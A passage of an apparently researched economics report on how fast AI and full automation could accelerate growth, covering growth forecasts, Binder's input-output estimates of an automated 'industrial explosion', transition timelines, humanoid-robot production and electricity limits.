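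The 92-year figure depends heavily on how fast computing power grows. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI chips grows 3.3-fold a year. At that pace Bara's physical bottleneck would last about 15 years, though shortages of chips or power would probably slow growth before then. The example also involves replacing only about half a million workers, and replacing more would take longer. It supports the claim that physical work will be automated later more strongly than it supports any particular date.

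### From AI research to the whole economy

Tom Davidson modeled AI research and economic output together in a 2023 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy. In his model, developers train larger AI systems with better algorithms, and the AI automates a growing share of both AI research and the rest of the economy. That attracts more investment, which pays for larger systems. Davidson's median estimate was that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of cognitive tasks to all of them.

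Epoch AI's GATE model, published in 2025, links AI development, the automation of work and economic growth in a similar way. It gives a larger role to investors who look ahead and choose how much to spend on chips and training. They may accept years of losses in return for a share of an automated economy, so spending can rise long before AI has much effect on output. But this depends on investors expecting automation and being able to raise the money.

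Davidson, Basil Halperin and two co-authors generalised the theory in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026) to cover any number of sectors and resources that speed one another up. They combine the strength of all these feedback loops into a single number, and growth accelerates by itself if that number is above one. Loops that are each too weak to sustain acceleration alone can therefore do so together.

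Consider the earlier example with a direct loop of 0.4 and a core loop of 0.5, which fell just short of the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues show that once revenue can pay for more computing power and data, the condition becomes:

core loop / (1 − direct loop) + economic loops > 1

The first term is 0.5 / 0.6, or 0.83, so economic loops with a combined strength of 0.17 would be enough to reach the threshold. These loops need not run through the whole economy, because a single company can spend its own sales revenue on chips. But outside investors currently provide most of the money that AI companies spend, so part of this loop could break if investors lost confidence. The economic loops are also slower than the core loop, because chips and data centres take longer to build than software takes to copy.

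### Forecasts of economic growth

Forecasts of growth differ mainly in which of these loops they include. Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) includes none. He multiplied the share of work AI would affect within ten years by the average cost saving on that work. About 20% of American work was exposed to AI, and he assumed that companies would find it profitable to use AI for a little under a quarter of that, or 4.6% of all work. With average cost savings of about 14%, productivity would rise by 0.66% over the decade, or less than 0.1% a year.

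The method is sound for a technology that makes a fixed set of tasks cheaper, but its answer is only as good as those two inputs. By the end of 2025 AI was already assisting with an estimated 5.7% of work tasks. That figure isn't directly comparable with Acemoglu's 4.6%, because AI can assist with a task without doing it profitably, but 4.6% now looks low for a whole decade. Acemoglu also left out the possibility that AI speeds up research, because he didn't expect that to matter much within ten years.

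Economists in one survey expected the US economy to grow by around 2.5% a year, close to its average since 1990. That forecast could still include a modest contribution from AI, because an ageing workforce would otherwise slow growth.

Anthropic's 2026 scenarios cover a much wider range, with growth of 2.4%, 5.4% or 15.4% a year.

| Annual growth | Doubling time | Size after 20 years (today = 1) |
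|---|---|---|
| 2.4% | 29 years | 1.6 |
| 5.4% | 13 years | 2.9 |
| 15.4% | 4.8 years | 17.5 |

The lowest scenario is almost the same as the economists' forecast, but the other two require larger gains. By a rough calculation, if AI cut the cost of every task in the economy by 30%, output would rise by about 43% in total. That would be enough to lift growth from 2.4% to 5.4% for about 12 years, so the middle scenario could come from existing kinds of AI spreading widely through the economy. The same gain would support the highest scenario's 15.4% growth for only three years. Sustaining that rate for longer would require AI that keeps taking over new tasks, or much faster progress in technology generally.

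A strict bottleneck wouldn't rule out the highest scenario in the near term. If one task in 20 still needed people and all the workers replaced elsewhere could move into it, output could rise twentyfold, which would take 21 years at 15.4% annual growth. If those workers couldn't move, the bottleneck would stop growth almost at once. The highest scenario therefore depends at least as much on how quickly people or robots can take up the remaining work, much of it physical, as on how fast AI research accelerates.

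## How fast could a fully automated industry grow?

Full automation means that machines can do every task in production, including making more machines. If it happened, the number of workers would no longer limit physical output. Some researchers expect an industrial explosion to follow, in which robots and automated factories build more of themselves and physical production grows very fast. Its speed would depend on how long a set of factories takes to produce a second set, which economists can estimate from official statistics.

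### Why a fixed workforce limits growth

US manufacturing grew 1.7% a year after inflation between 1997 and 2022, according to the *Annual Report on the U.S. Manufacturing Economy* (Thomas, 2024). At that rate, output doubles in 41 years. Manufacturers could build machines faster than this, but they would have nobody to run the extra ones. In a workshop with ten machinists and ten lathes, an eleventh lathe is useful when another breaks down, but a twentieth mostly stands idle. By a common rule of thumb in economics, doubling all the machines and buildings raises output by only about a quarter if the number of workers stays the same, but doubles output if the number of workers doubles too.

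Binder notes that people consume about four-fifths of today's output and that most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment, so little goes into expansion.

If factories could also make robots and the computers that control them, they could supply an operator for every new machine they built. Output would then grow in proportion to the stock of machines and could keep growing without new inventions. Standard theory says that rich countries need new ideas to keep growing because it assumes that workers can't be manufactured.

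Automation might also make growth speed up over time. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) reviews the arguments about whether AI could make growth ten times faster. It describes how automation might restore the increasing returns behind past accelerations in growth. Returns are increasing when doubling every input more than doubles output, for example because a larger economy also makes more discoveries. Binder's main calculation leaves out increasing returns, so it gives a constant growth rate.

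### An economy with one good

Imagine an economy that makes a single good, which serves as raw material, fuel and equipment. It has 75 tonnes of equipment and produces 100 tonnes a year, so each tonne of yearly output needs 0.75 tonnes of equipment. Production uses up 50 tonnes as material and fuel. A tenth of the equipment wears out each year, so another 7.5 tonnes go to replacing it. Robots do the work and nobody consumes anything, so the remaining 42.5 tonnes become new equipment. Dividing 42.5 by 75 gives a growth rate of 0.57 a year:

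growth rate = (share of output left after production) / (capital per unit of yearly output) − (wear rate) = 0.5 / 0.75 − 0.1 = 0.57

The doubling time is 0.69 / 0.57 years, or about 15 months. The growth rate of 0.57 per year is the Von Neumann growth rate, the fastest steady rate at which an economy can expand if it reinvests all its output. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to calculate it for an economy with many goods.

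By this formula, the growth rate would rise only to 0.67 if the equipment never wore out. Running the equipment for twice as many hours would halve the amount needed per tonne of output and raise the rate to 1.23, a doubling time of less than seven months.

### From one good to 400 industries

When an economy makes more than one good, its growth also depends on how much of each it makes. Suppose it makes only steel and machines. Making $1 of steel a year requires $1 of machines. Making $1 of machines a year requires 50 cents of existing machines and uses up 50 cents of steel. If the economy has $100 of machines, it can put $50 of them in steel mills and $50 in machine factories. The mills make $50 of steel a year, just enough for the factories to make $100 of machines. If $10 of those replace worn-out machines, the stock of machines grows by 90% a year.

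If steel needed twice as much equipment, the same output would take $150 of machines, and growth would fall to 57%. If the economy also had hairdressers, the fastest-growing mix would exclude them, because neither steel mills nor machine factories use haircuts.

Binder's series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) applies this method to the United States. Input-output tables record what each industry buys from every other industry. He uses the 2017 tables, the most recent detailed set, which cover about 400 industries. Other official data show how much equipment and how many buildings each industry has, and how fast they wear out. He adds roads, water systems and public power stations, because private industry depends on them. Growth at a steady rate g then requires, for every good:

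yearly output = amount used up in production + replacement of worn-out capital + g × capital stock of that good

The Von Neumann growth rate is the largest g for which every industry can satisfy this equation at once. The calculation also gives the mix of industries that achieves this rate. In that mix, construction rises from 4.7% of output to 19.5%, and machinery from 1.1% to 17.1%.

The tables record dollars rather than tonnes, but this does not affect the growth rate, even after automation changes prices, if each category contains one product that sells at one price. If steel costs $800 a tonne, counting it in dollars multiplies both the steel produced and the steel used by 800, so the growth rate stays the same. The problem is that a category such as machinery contains thousands of products. One machine that is very hard to make could hold up the whole economy, and the tables would not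 show it. The capital data are coarser still, with about 70 industry groups, so Binder has to assume that all the industries in a group need the same amount of capital per dollar of output.

Input-output tables have worked well for short-term forecasts. In 1945 their inventor, Wassily Leontief, used them to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and was within a couple of percentage points, according to Binder. Using them to predict an economy in which machinery's share is 16 times larger is much more demanding.

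Binder's results also describe physical quantities, so they can't be compared directly with GDP forecasts. If the number of machines doubled while their price halved, their total value would not change.

### What the calculation gives

Binder calculates growth rates for several levels of equipment use and labour cost. The first row of the table uses the hours that American plants actually ran. Doubling times in years are in brackets.

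| How long equipment runs | Labour is free | Robots and computing priced in | Robots and computing cost ten times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's hours | 0.61 (1.1) | 0.56 (1.2) | 0.33 (2.1) |
| Round the clock, with realistic downtime | 0.85 (0.8) | 0.79 (0.9) | 0.46 (1.5) |
| Every hour of the week, with no downtime | 1.38 (0.5) | 1.26 (0.55) | 0.69 (1.0) |

An automated factory would probably run for more hours than today's factories but would still have to stop for repairs, so 0.79 per year is a reasonable central figure for the growth rate. Allowing for resource depletion and construction delays lowers it to 0.59, a doubling time of 14 months.

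Less detailed tables for 18 rich countries, including the United States, give similar results. The average rate with free labour is 0.54, excluding Ireland and Britain, whose data are unreliable. Germany has the lowest rate, at 0.39. So the result is not peculiar to American industry.

Binder assumes a robot body that costs $30,000 to make, works nearly all the time and replaces about four full-time workers. If it does $30 of work an hour, it earns back its cost in six weeks. The economy takes much longer to double because a robot also needs a factory to work in, and the factory needs steel, power and machine tools. Even free labour would therefore raise the growth rate only from 0.56 to 0.61.

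For computing, he uses an estimate that one petaflop per second (a million billion calculations a second) is enough to match a human brain. By that estimate, a $425,000 installation built around a server with eight AI chips could replace 130 workers. But plausible estimates for the brain span a factor of 10,000, so the true requirement could be far outside the cases in the table.

In a table in Binder's August article, a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips cuts growth by about two-fifths in the first two rows and by more in the third. This contradicts his statement that such an increase would not significantly affect the growth rate. The economy would still double every year or two at the higher cost.

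Binder's central case also assumes that AI is much cheaper than people. At the rental price he uses, the computing power to replace a worker who earns $70,000 a year costs about $1,100. An AI that was barely cheaper than that worker would still count as AGI, but it could need about 65 times as much computing power. Binder replies that the cost of a given AI ability falls quickly, so an AI that was at first as expensive as a person would cost a fraction as much within a year. Costs have fallen that quickly for past models, but they would have to keep doing so while demand for chips was rising sharply.

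### What full automation assumes

The calculation assumes full automation and does not estimate how likely it is. A forum user who shared Moorhouse's podcast interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), objected that Binder shows an industrial explosion is possible but says very little about its likelihood. Binder partly agrees. He says economists who predict slow growth may be right, but they are implicitly predicting that full automation won't happen.

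Binder argues that an AI able to do every remote job could also run a factory, because doing all those jobs already requires spatial reasoning, predicting how objects move and real-time control. Such an AI would need only a body, and the necessary hardware has existed for decades. People have used remote-controlled arms to handle radioactive material since the 1940s, and have since used similar equipment to build undersea structures and perform surgery. Amputees farm and weld with prostheses that have only two rigid fingers.

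These examples show that crude hardware can do skilled work under good control. They are weaker evidence that it can do the work quickly, because, as Binder notes, remote control was worth using only where a person could not be present. Slow robots could also increase the amount of other equipment a factory needs. If a robot took twice as long as a person to load a machine tool, the tool might stand idle for longer, and the factory would need more tools for the same output. The tenfold-cost case doesn't include this effect.

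Not every task has to be automated at the start, either. As the previous section explained, if people still had to do one task in 20, output could rise twentyfold as long as all the other workers could move into that task. But at Binder's central rate of 0.79, that rise would take less than four years, so tens of millions of people would have to change jobs in that time. Binder expects engineers to have automated the remaining tasks by then.

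### Davidson and Hadshar's estimates

*The industrial explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) divides the process into three stages: AI directing human workers, then fully autonomous robot factories, and eventually nanotechnology, in which very small machines build almost any structure.

They think the first stage could raise physical output about tenfold within a few years. AI could watch workers through cameras and advise them on each step, which might double what each person produces. Better management might triple the output of firms, and office workers who moved to manual jobs might double the manual workforce. The management figure seems high because it comes from comparing average firms with the very best, and some of that gap comes from better equipment, which advice can't provide. Binder, in the third part of his series, attributes only about a third of the productivity gap between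 good and bad plants to things AI could fix, such as poor management.

For the second stage, Davidson and Hadshar estimate how fast robots could double with today's physical technology but abundant AI. One method compares manufacturing output with the equipment and buildings used to produce it. They state that American manufacturers produced $2.6 billion of value in 2022 with $5.4 billion of physical capital, but both figures should be in trillions. Thomas gives manufacturing's value added in 2022 as $2.6 trillion. The capital figure is also implausibly low, since hotels and restaurants alone held about $1 trillion of fixed assets that year, according to CEIC's *United States NIPA 2023*, which republishes official data. The mistake doesn't affect the result because it cancels out when one figure is divided by the other.

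The division gives a doubling time of about two years. This ignores compounding, which would shorten it to 1.4 years, and wear of 10% a year, which would then lengthen it to 1.8. Davidson and Hadshar then reduce their estimate to a year or less, mainly because they expect AI to make factories two to four times as productive.

Binder gets a similar doubling time without any such gain, probably partly because his economy specialises in industries that need little capital. Construction makes up a fifth of his fastest-growing economy, and CEIC lists $489 billion of fixed assets for American construction firms in 2023, less than half of what hotels and restaurants held.

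Davidson and Hadshar's other method estimates how soon a humanoid robot could pay for itself. A manual worker earns about $40,000 a year, and a robot that worked day and night under expert control might do six times as much work. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. They lengthen this to between one and two years because new factories are expensive and building them in weeks would cost even more. They then shorten it to about one year because AI would replace the engineers and managers whose pay is part of a robot's cost. These adjustments are rough, and Davidson and Hadshar give this method less weight.

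In their summary, they say that robot factories could copy themselves about once a year, but their appendix ends with an estimate of "a few years". The world's stock of robots took six years to double most recently, while solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have at times doubled about every two years. Their agreement with Binder is weaker evidence than it looks, because the two sets of estimates are not independent. They credit Binder and Constantin Arnscheidt with suggesting the first method, and Binder thanks Davidson for comments.

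### Different production methods

So far, Binder has assumed that robots take over the jobs in today's factories. In the third part of his series, he asks how much faster an automated economy could grow with production methods suited to automation, still using only technology that exists or has existed.

He is most confident about removing what only human staff need, such as offices, driver's cabs and payroll departments. This change alone gives a growth rate of 0.88, after allowing for construction delays. Other gains come from running every plant more like the best ones, using more labour in place of machinery, and building cheaper equipment that wears out sooner. Building a machine to last 30 years makes little sense if the economy doubles every year, because after ten years the economy would be about a thousand times larger and the machine would hardly matter. All these changes together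 give a rate of 1.3 to 1.4.

Older production methods could also speed up growth. Binder calculates that the American economy of 1947 had a Von Neumann growth rate more than twice that of 2017. Manufacturers have spent decades replacing workers with expensive machinery, which raises both output per worker and the capital needed per unit of output. If robots made labour cheap, a 1947 steel mill with fifty workers could be a better choice than a modern one with five workers and far more machinery.

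When Binder lets each comparable industry use its best method from any of five years, and adds most of the other changes, the rate reaches 1.7 to 1.8 a year. His overall estimate is between 1 and 2 a year, a doubling time of four to eight months. The upper part of this range is speculative. Only 97 of the 398 industries make products similar enough to compare with those in older tables, and some of those comparisons use inflation-adjusted prices instead of physical units.

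### Learning and the upper limit

Growth would speed up further if experience made machines cheaper to build. Davidson and Hadshar collect estimates of how many times production must double before costs halve. The estimates are about three doublings for the whole economy and one to ten for most industries, but only 0.2 for computer chips. They expect the number of robots to double one to five times before its growth rate doubles.

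Suppose the industry's first doubling takes a year and its growth rate doubles after every three doublings. If the growth rate rises gradually, each doubling takes about 21% less time than the one before. Ten doublings, a thousandfold increase, then take 4.4 years instead of the ten they would take at a constant growth rate. If the growth rate doubles only after every five doublings, the same thousandfold increase takes 5.8 years.

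Cheaper robots alone would not have this effect. In Binder's calculation, even free robots and computing barely raise the growth rate, because buildings, machine tools and metals make up most of what has to be copied. Those would need to become cheaper too. Davidson and Hadshar recognise that another kind of capital could hold back growth if it improved more slowly than robots.

They also extend the learning curve to the largest number of robots that sunlight could power, about a billion times the number of humanoid robots built so far. At that point, their middle estimate for the doubling time is a few hours, and their fastest is less than a second. No factory could copy itself in a second, so a learning curve can't be trusted when extended that far.

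In good conditions, fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks. Davidson and Hadshar first treated such figures as an upper limit on how fast robots could multiply, but Davidson conceded in reply to a reader that this was the wrong term. Engineers might design something that reproduces faster than any animal, or they might find that nothing so small and fast can build a whole economy. Rats also depend on food that plants have already made, whereas a self-sustaining industry would have to produce all its own inputs. The animal figures show that complex physical things can copy themselves in weeks, but they don't establish that machine tools and chip factories can do the same.

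In the fourth part of his series, Binder looks for a limit in engineering instead, starting with energy. If a solar panel takes 100 units of energy to make and produces 10 a day, it needs ten days to produce as much energy as was used to make it. An economy that ran on such panels could not grow faster than 10% a day, or double in less than about a week, even if nothing else limited its growth.

Binder designs a solar power system that can be copied quickly, with thin plastic panels meant to last only a year. The system could double in about 16 days, even when storage, 1,000-kilometre power lines and the factories that make the parts are included. Some of the technology, such as the light-absorbing material in the panels, is not yet produced on a large scale. The estimate also applies only to the energy system. Binder thinks robots and computer chips, which have longer supply chains, could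 take longer to double. With today's methods, free energy would raise the growth rate of the whole economy only from 1.15 to about 1.5.

### Who would want the output?

All these growth rates assume that owners reinvest everything. According to Binder, an economy that reinvested half its output would double every 20 months, and so would the goods and services people received. That figure corresponds to factories that run round the clock, with no allowance for depletion or construction delays. With his allowances for both, the doubling time would be about 28 months.

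It also matters whether the half is measured before or after replacing worn-out equipment. In the one-good economy, 50 tonnes remain after production. If people consumed four-fifths of that, as they do of output today, 10 tonnes would be left, and 7.5 of those would replace worn-out equipment. The economy would then grow by only 3.3% a year and take 21 years to double. Davidson says today's rate of reinvestment would make each doubling take five times as long, but in this example it takes 17 times as long. A fully automated economy could therefore grow at an ordinary pace if its owners kept today's spending habits.

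Would they? High returns give people a reason to save more. In a standard model of saving, which Binder also uses:

chosen growth rate = (maximum growth rate − impatience) / (how quickly extra consumption loses its value)

Impatience is the rate at which people discount the future, partly because they might not live to enjoy it. If it is 10% a year and the last term is 1.5, a maximum rate of 0.59 gives actual growth of about 0.32, or a doubling time of 2.2 years. This matches Binder's result. But the model assumes a single planner who decides for everyone, and real owners might spend more or be taxed to support people who had lost their wages.

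Binder thinks competition would push reinvestment higher than the model suggests. If two countries started out the same size and could each grow at a rate of 0.8 per year, one that reinvested everything would be more than twice as large after two years as one that reinvested half. Companies competing for market share would face similar pressure.

The fastest-growing economy could grow without households buying more each year, because most of its products are machines, metals and buildings that other factories buy. This only partly answers the common objection that there would not be enough buyers, since investors still need some reason to keep adding factories, such as expected sales to consumers later or a government that wants weapons.

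Binder argues that consumer demand would last for some time, because giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. Output would grow tenfold in five and a half years if it doubled every 20 months, or in a little over three if it doubled every year. People would then want other things, such as custom-built mansions or round-the-clock personal care, but most unmet need is among people who can't afford to pay. Unless those people received a share of the new income, producers could run short of paying customers well before everyone's needs were met. This limit would not apply to a government building drones to stay ahead of a rival.

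## How long would the changeover from today's economy take?

Even if machines could do all the work, today's economy could not immediately start doubling every year, because it makes too little of the metal and machinery that factories need. Primary metals are 0.6% of American output but would be 6.7% of the fastest-growing mix of output in *The AI Industrial Explosion*. Machinery's share would have to rise sixteenfold, and few capable robots exist yet. The growth rates in the previous section would therefore apply only after several years of rebuilding.

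### A new sector that reinvests everything

Binder first treats the changeover as the growth of a single new sector. Investors build automated factories whose only product is more automated factories. Because the sector reinvests all its output, its capital stock K grows at the Von Neumann rate g. The existing economy produces Y a year, stays the same size and gives the new sector a fixed share s of its output each year:

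rate of change of K = gK + sY

If the sector starts with nothing, its capital after t years is:

K = (sY / g) × (e^(gt) − 1)

Total output has doubled once the new sector produces as much as the old economy. If a unit of yearly output needs k units of capital, this happens when K = kY. Solving for t gives:

time to double = ln(1 + gk/s) / g

Private investment in the United States is about 18% of GDP, and about 13% of GDP goes into physical capital such as buildings and equipment. Binder treats 13% as a rough upper limit on s, since automated factories couldn't use most of what the rest of the economy makes. With g = 0.6 and k = 3, the formula gives 4.5 years when s is 13% and 12.5 years when s is 0.1%, close to Binder's own figures of about five and twelve years.

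Most of the growth comes late. With s at 13%, the new sector has 6% of the capital it needs after one year, 17% after two and 36% after three. Total output then doubles a second time in only 1.8 years.

The newcomer's growth rate matters far more than its size, as in the overtaking rule. If investors halve s, the sector is half as large at every date but grows just as fast, so the changeover takes only about one more doubling, or a little over a year.

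| Share of output invested | Years to double if g = 0.3 | If g = 0.6 | If g = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | 6.9 | 4.5 | 2.8 |
| 1% | 15.0 | 8.7 | 4.9 |
| 0.1% | 22.7 | 12.5 | 6.8 |

A k of 3 is probably too high. It is roughly right for the whole American economy, including its houses and offices, but a sector that needed $3 of capital for each dollar of yearly output could not grow 60% a year. The one-good economy of the previous section had a k of 1.5, which would cut the wait from 4.5 years to about 3.5.

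The formula overstates what the new sector could buy. Much of today's investment consists of houses and other things that can't be used to make steel or machine tools, and the industries that supply machine tools can't fill a sudden surge in orders.

### Expanding 71 industries together

Binder's fuller model deals with this by dividing the American economy into 71 industries. An imaginary planner decides at every moment how much of each industry's capacity to use and where to build more. No industry can exceed its capacity, and output must now cover household consumption as well as production and expansion. In the basic version, consumption and foreign trade stay at today's levels.

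The planner's final goal hardly affects the result. Someone who wanted as many shoes as possible in 20 years would do best to build up machinery and metals first and switch to shoes near the end. Economists call this the turnpike theorem, because drivers on long journeys take the motorway even when it isn't the most direct route.

Industries double at very different times. Machinery and metals double within months, because the economy makes so little of them now. Electricity and other utilities take longest, because they are already a large part of the economy, which leaves less elsewhere to divert to them, and because power stations need a lot of capital. Since all production uses energy, Binder treats utilities as the best single measure of how large the economy has become.

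| Assumptions | Years until utilities double | Until they reach 4 times today's output | Until they reach 8 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour, today's operating hours | 4.1 | 5.8 | 7.2 |
| Robots and computing priced in, today's hours | 4.3 | 6.2 | 7.7 |
| Robots and computing priced in, round the clock | 2.4 | 3.8 | 4.9 |

By the third doubling, the economy is close to its maximum growth rate. In the round-the-clock case, that doubling takes 1.1 years, and the fastest possible doubling in this model takes just under a year.

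Running plants for longer hours saves far more time than free labour does, because it raises output before anything new is built. But the 2.4-year figure depends on every plant being able to run day and night from the start, when few of the robots needed for the extra shifts would exist. People could work some of those shifts if enough were willing.

Binder finds that scrapping or converting existing American buildings and machines would save a few months at most. The country's fixed assets are worth about $50 trillion, but most are either already used for things people need or, like housing, useless for making machinery.

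### Construction delays and saving

The results so far assume that a factory starts producing as soon as someone pays for it. Tesla built its Shanghai car plant in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years. Builders spend the money gradually, so the average delay between spending and production is about half the construction time. Binder thinks an automated economy could keep this delay, averaged across buildings and equipment, to between 0.3 and 0.5 years. With a delay of that length, utilities would take about four years to double instead of 2.4.

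The basic version also requires a very high saving rate. With consumption fixed, investment passes 60% of GDP by the second year and approaches 90% by the fourth. Binder doubts that any real economy would hold consumption down for that long, so he also caps the saving rate. The table shows his results for plants that run round the clock.

| Maximum saving rate | Average delay | Years until utilities double | Until they reach 4 times today's output |
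|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | None | 2.6 | 4.5 |
| 50% | Half a year | 4.3 | 6.6 |
| 50% | One year | 5.8 | 8.4 |
| 30% | None | 3.8 | 6.6 |
| 30% | Half a year | 5.3 | 8.5 |
| 30% | One year | 6.7 | More than 10 |

With a saving rate of 50% and a half-year delay, utilities double in 4.3 years and double again 2.3 years later. Saving more than about 70% makes no difference, because the industries that make machines and buildings can't expand any faster.

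Binder describes 30% as roughly today's saving rate, but that seems high given his own figure of 18% of GDP for private investment. Government investment would close only part of the gap. At a 20% saving rate, utilities take just under six years to double even with no delays. A one-year delay would probably stretch that to eight or nine years, which is how long the first doubling could take if saving rates and building times stayed as they are now.

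### How fast robot production could rise

With round-the-clock operation, Binder's model projects more than 20 million robots around the fourth year and hundreds of millions by the eighth. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for Epoch AI (Denain and Rivière, 2026), puts world production in 2025 at about 16,000 humanoid robots, 81,000 four-legged robots and 570,000 industrial arms. Humanoid production had been doubling every six months, but it started from a tiny base, and the robots were mostly for research and marketing.

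Denain and Rivière ask how fast production could rise if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work. They assume that human managers and workers run the expansion and that robots don't build more robots. As a guide, they collect cases in which war or another emergency suddenly raised demand.

| Product | Yearly growth factor before | Yearly growth factor after |
|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 |
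| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | About 1 | 4.65 |
| Small piloted drones worldwide, Ukraine war | 1.11 | 1.32 |
| US and EU artillery shells, Ukraine war | About 1 | 1.7 |

They conclude that in the most comparable cases the growth factor rose 1.4 to 2.2 times. That range leaves out the two extremes, rubber at 4.65 times and the drones at 1.2 times. They expect the world to be making around 200,000 humanoids a year at the end of 2027. If demand jumped then, these cases suggest that production would reach 10 to 30 million a year by the end of 2030.

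The estimate is lower when it is based on factories and parts. Building a new plant takes six to nine months in China if cost is no constraint, but usually more than two years in the West. Converting an American car plant takes six to ten months. Making 10 million humanoid robots a year would require about 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas and perhaps 40,000 to 120,000 workers to run them, so finding staff should not be the main difficulty.

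The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gears that turn a motor's fast spin into enough force to move a limb. The world makes about 3 million planetary reducers a year, and a humanoid robot needs about six, so current output could supply at most about 500,000 robots a year, and only if no one else bought any. Denain and Rivière think strong demand could raise reducer output 10 to 30 times, since making them requires neither clean rooms nor the precision of chipmaking. More dexterous hands would need many more small reducers, though warehouses and light manufacturing may not need such hands.

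Considering both factories and parts, they think 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year is clearly achievable by the end of 2030 and 5 to 10 million is plausible. They think more than 15 million would require things to go unusually well.

Binder considers his robot numbers broadly comparable with these, apart from an initial delay while the first robot factories open. His numbers fit the middle of the plausible range. If production grew at a constant percentage rate from 200,000 a year to 7.5 million over three years, the world would have about 6 million new humanoids by then, and about 20 million after a fourth year of growth at the same rate. If production reached only 2 million a year after three years and kept growing at its own constant rate, the total after four years would be between 5 and 6 million. Specialised machines such as self-driving excavators could also do part of the work.

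Production of humanoid robots has risen quickly in 2026. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) reports that manufacturers shipped more than 22,000 in the first half of the year, nearly four times as many as a year earlier. They shipped another 16,000 in the third quarter, according to Counterpoint data reported by the Chinese financial site Eastmoney in *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026). If the fourth quarter only matches the third, the total for 2026 will be about 54,000, more than three times Denain and Rivière's figure for 2025. Production would have to double about every ten months from the third quarter's pace to reach the 200,000 a year they assume for the end of 2027.

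Few of these robots do the work an industrial explosion requires. Counterpoint found that over 60% of shipments in the first half were for entertainment, research or collecting training data, while 13% were for manufacturing and 5% for warehouses and logistics. Those last two groups total about 4,000 robots in six months. Most of the growth in the third quarter came from robots that serve the public in places such as parks and shops. The market-research firm IDC (2026) forecasts shipments of just over 510,000 in 2030, a third of the low end of the range Denain and Rivière consider clearly achievable. The forecasts don't necessarily conflict, because Denain and Rivière assume a sudden leap in what robots can do.

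Tesla's experience shows what can go wrong between a prototype and mass production. By September 2026 it was building several hundred of its Optimus humanoids a week, but their hands broke, suppliers couldn't keep up and the software coped badly with unfamiliar tasks (Lambert 2026, *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize*). A month later the company was aiming to deliver the first ones to customers in late 2027 (Lambert 2026, *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*). AGI might fix the software quickly and could help design a better hand, but Tesla would still have to test the hand for wear and find someone to make it in volume.

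AgiBot, the largest maker of humanoid robots, had built 20,000 by September. The company says that designing for mass production, organising suppliers and maintaining robots after delivery are separate challenges from building a working prototype (Global Times, *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth*, 2026).

### What an optimal planner leaves out

Binder's planner knows from the first day that automated factories will work and which industries they will need. A real reducer maker has to decide whether to build a plant for robots that may not sell for years. If it waits two years, robot makers may have to wait too. Binder accepts that investors might hesitate at first and that early construction could be slow while builders learn automated methods. Under the simple formula, investing only 1% of output still doubles the total in under nine years, which suggests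 that general caution would delay the changeover rather than prevent it. But that money would have to reach every essential supplier, including those that make dull and unfamiliar parts.

Permits cause a similar problem. A planner with perfect foresight could apply for them long before it needed a new power station, whereas most companies apply only once they can see the demand. Each round of expansion would then include the wait for approval as well as the construction time.

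The planner also never builds the wrong thing. Suppose a fifth of all new equipment in the previous section's one-good economy were useless because it was badly designed or in the wrong place. Growth would fall from 0.57 to 0.43 a year, and the doubling time would rise from about 15 months to 19. In practice, mistakes would probably be most common in the early years, because nobody would have run such an economy before.

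Some of the model's other assumptions make the changeover too slow. The model uses today's production methods and starts from today's economy, although companies would probably have built many more automated plants by the time AGI arrived. It also keeps foreign trade at current levels. A single country could import the machines it lacked, though the world as a whole could not.

The planner also moves steel and construction crews to where they are most useful without paying for them, whereas real investors would have to outbid the people already using them. Binder therefore expects the prices of physical goods to rise at first and fall only later. If machinery doubled in price, the same budget would buy half as much, which in the simple formula has the same effect as halving s and adds about a year. High prices would also encourage owners to reopen idle factories and add shifts, which could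 mean hiring more people until there were enough robots.

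## Which resource limits would slow or stop the expansion?

An automated economy would still need metal, fuel, electricity and land. A shortage of any of these could make growth more expensive, delay it or end it, and these effects differ greatly in size.

The one-good economy described earlier grows at 0.57 a year. If mines make up 2% of its equipment and poorer ore triples the equipment they need, growth falls only to 0.54. If instead every new machine must wait five years for an electricity connection, growth falls to about 0.18, a doubling time of four years. If instead the economy can never use more than a thousand times today's energy, growth stays at 0.57 for about twelve years and then stops.

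### Shortages of power and parts

American data centres used 183 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2024, about 4% of the national total, and their demand grew 16% in 2025, according to Scientific American. The same article gives projections of 325 to 580 TWh for 2028. From the 2025 level, reaching the low figure would require growth of about 15% a year, close to the 2025 rate, while reaching the high figure would require about 40% a year.

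The American power industry has little recent experience with growth. U.S. electricity consumption has barely risen since 2007, so utilities and regulators planned for flat demand, according to CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*. The National Center for Energy Analytics' *The Rise of AI* forecasts that gas turbines and engines will supply most of the new power for AI over the next two to five years. It describes new nuclear plants and long-distance transmission lines as feasible in five to ten years. Binder projects that an industrial explosion would double all American electricity generation in about four years, too soon for most of those plants and lines to contribute unless builders became much faster.

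Running the AI itself might take a modest part of that power. Binder assumes that one server draws 12 kilowatts and replaces 130 workers. At that rate, replacing all of America's roughly 160 million workers would take 130 TWh a year, less than data centres used in 2024. If AI needed ten times as much computing, it would use 1,300 TWh, nearly a third of national consumption. Today's shortage is therefore better evidence of how slowly the power industry responds than of how much electricity an automated economy would need.

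Data-centre parts are also scarce. Carollo and colleagues, who traced higher memory-chip prices to data-centre construction, say prices of some data-centre equipment may keep rising for a time as demand exceeds production capacity. High prices give manufacturers a reason to expand, but chip plants take years to build.

### Can chip production double every year?

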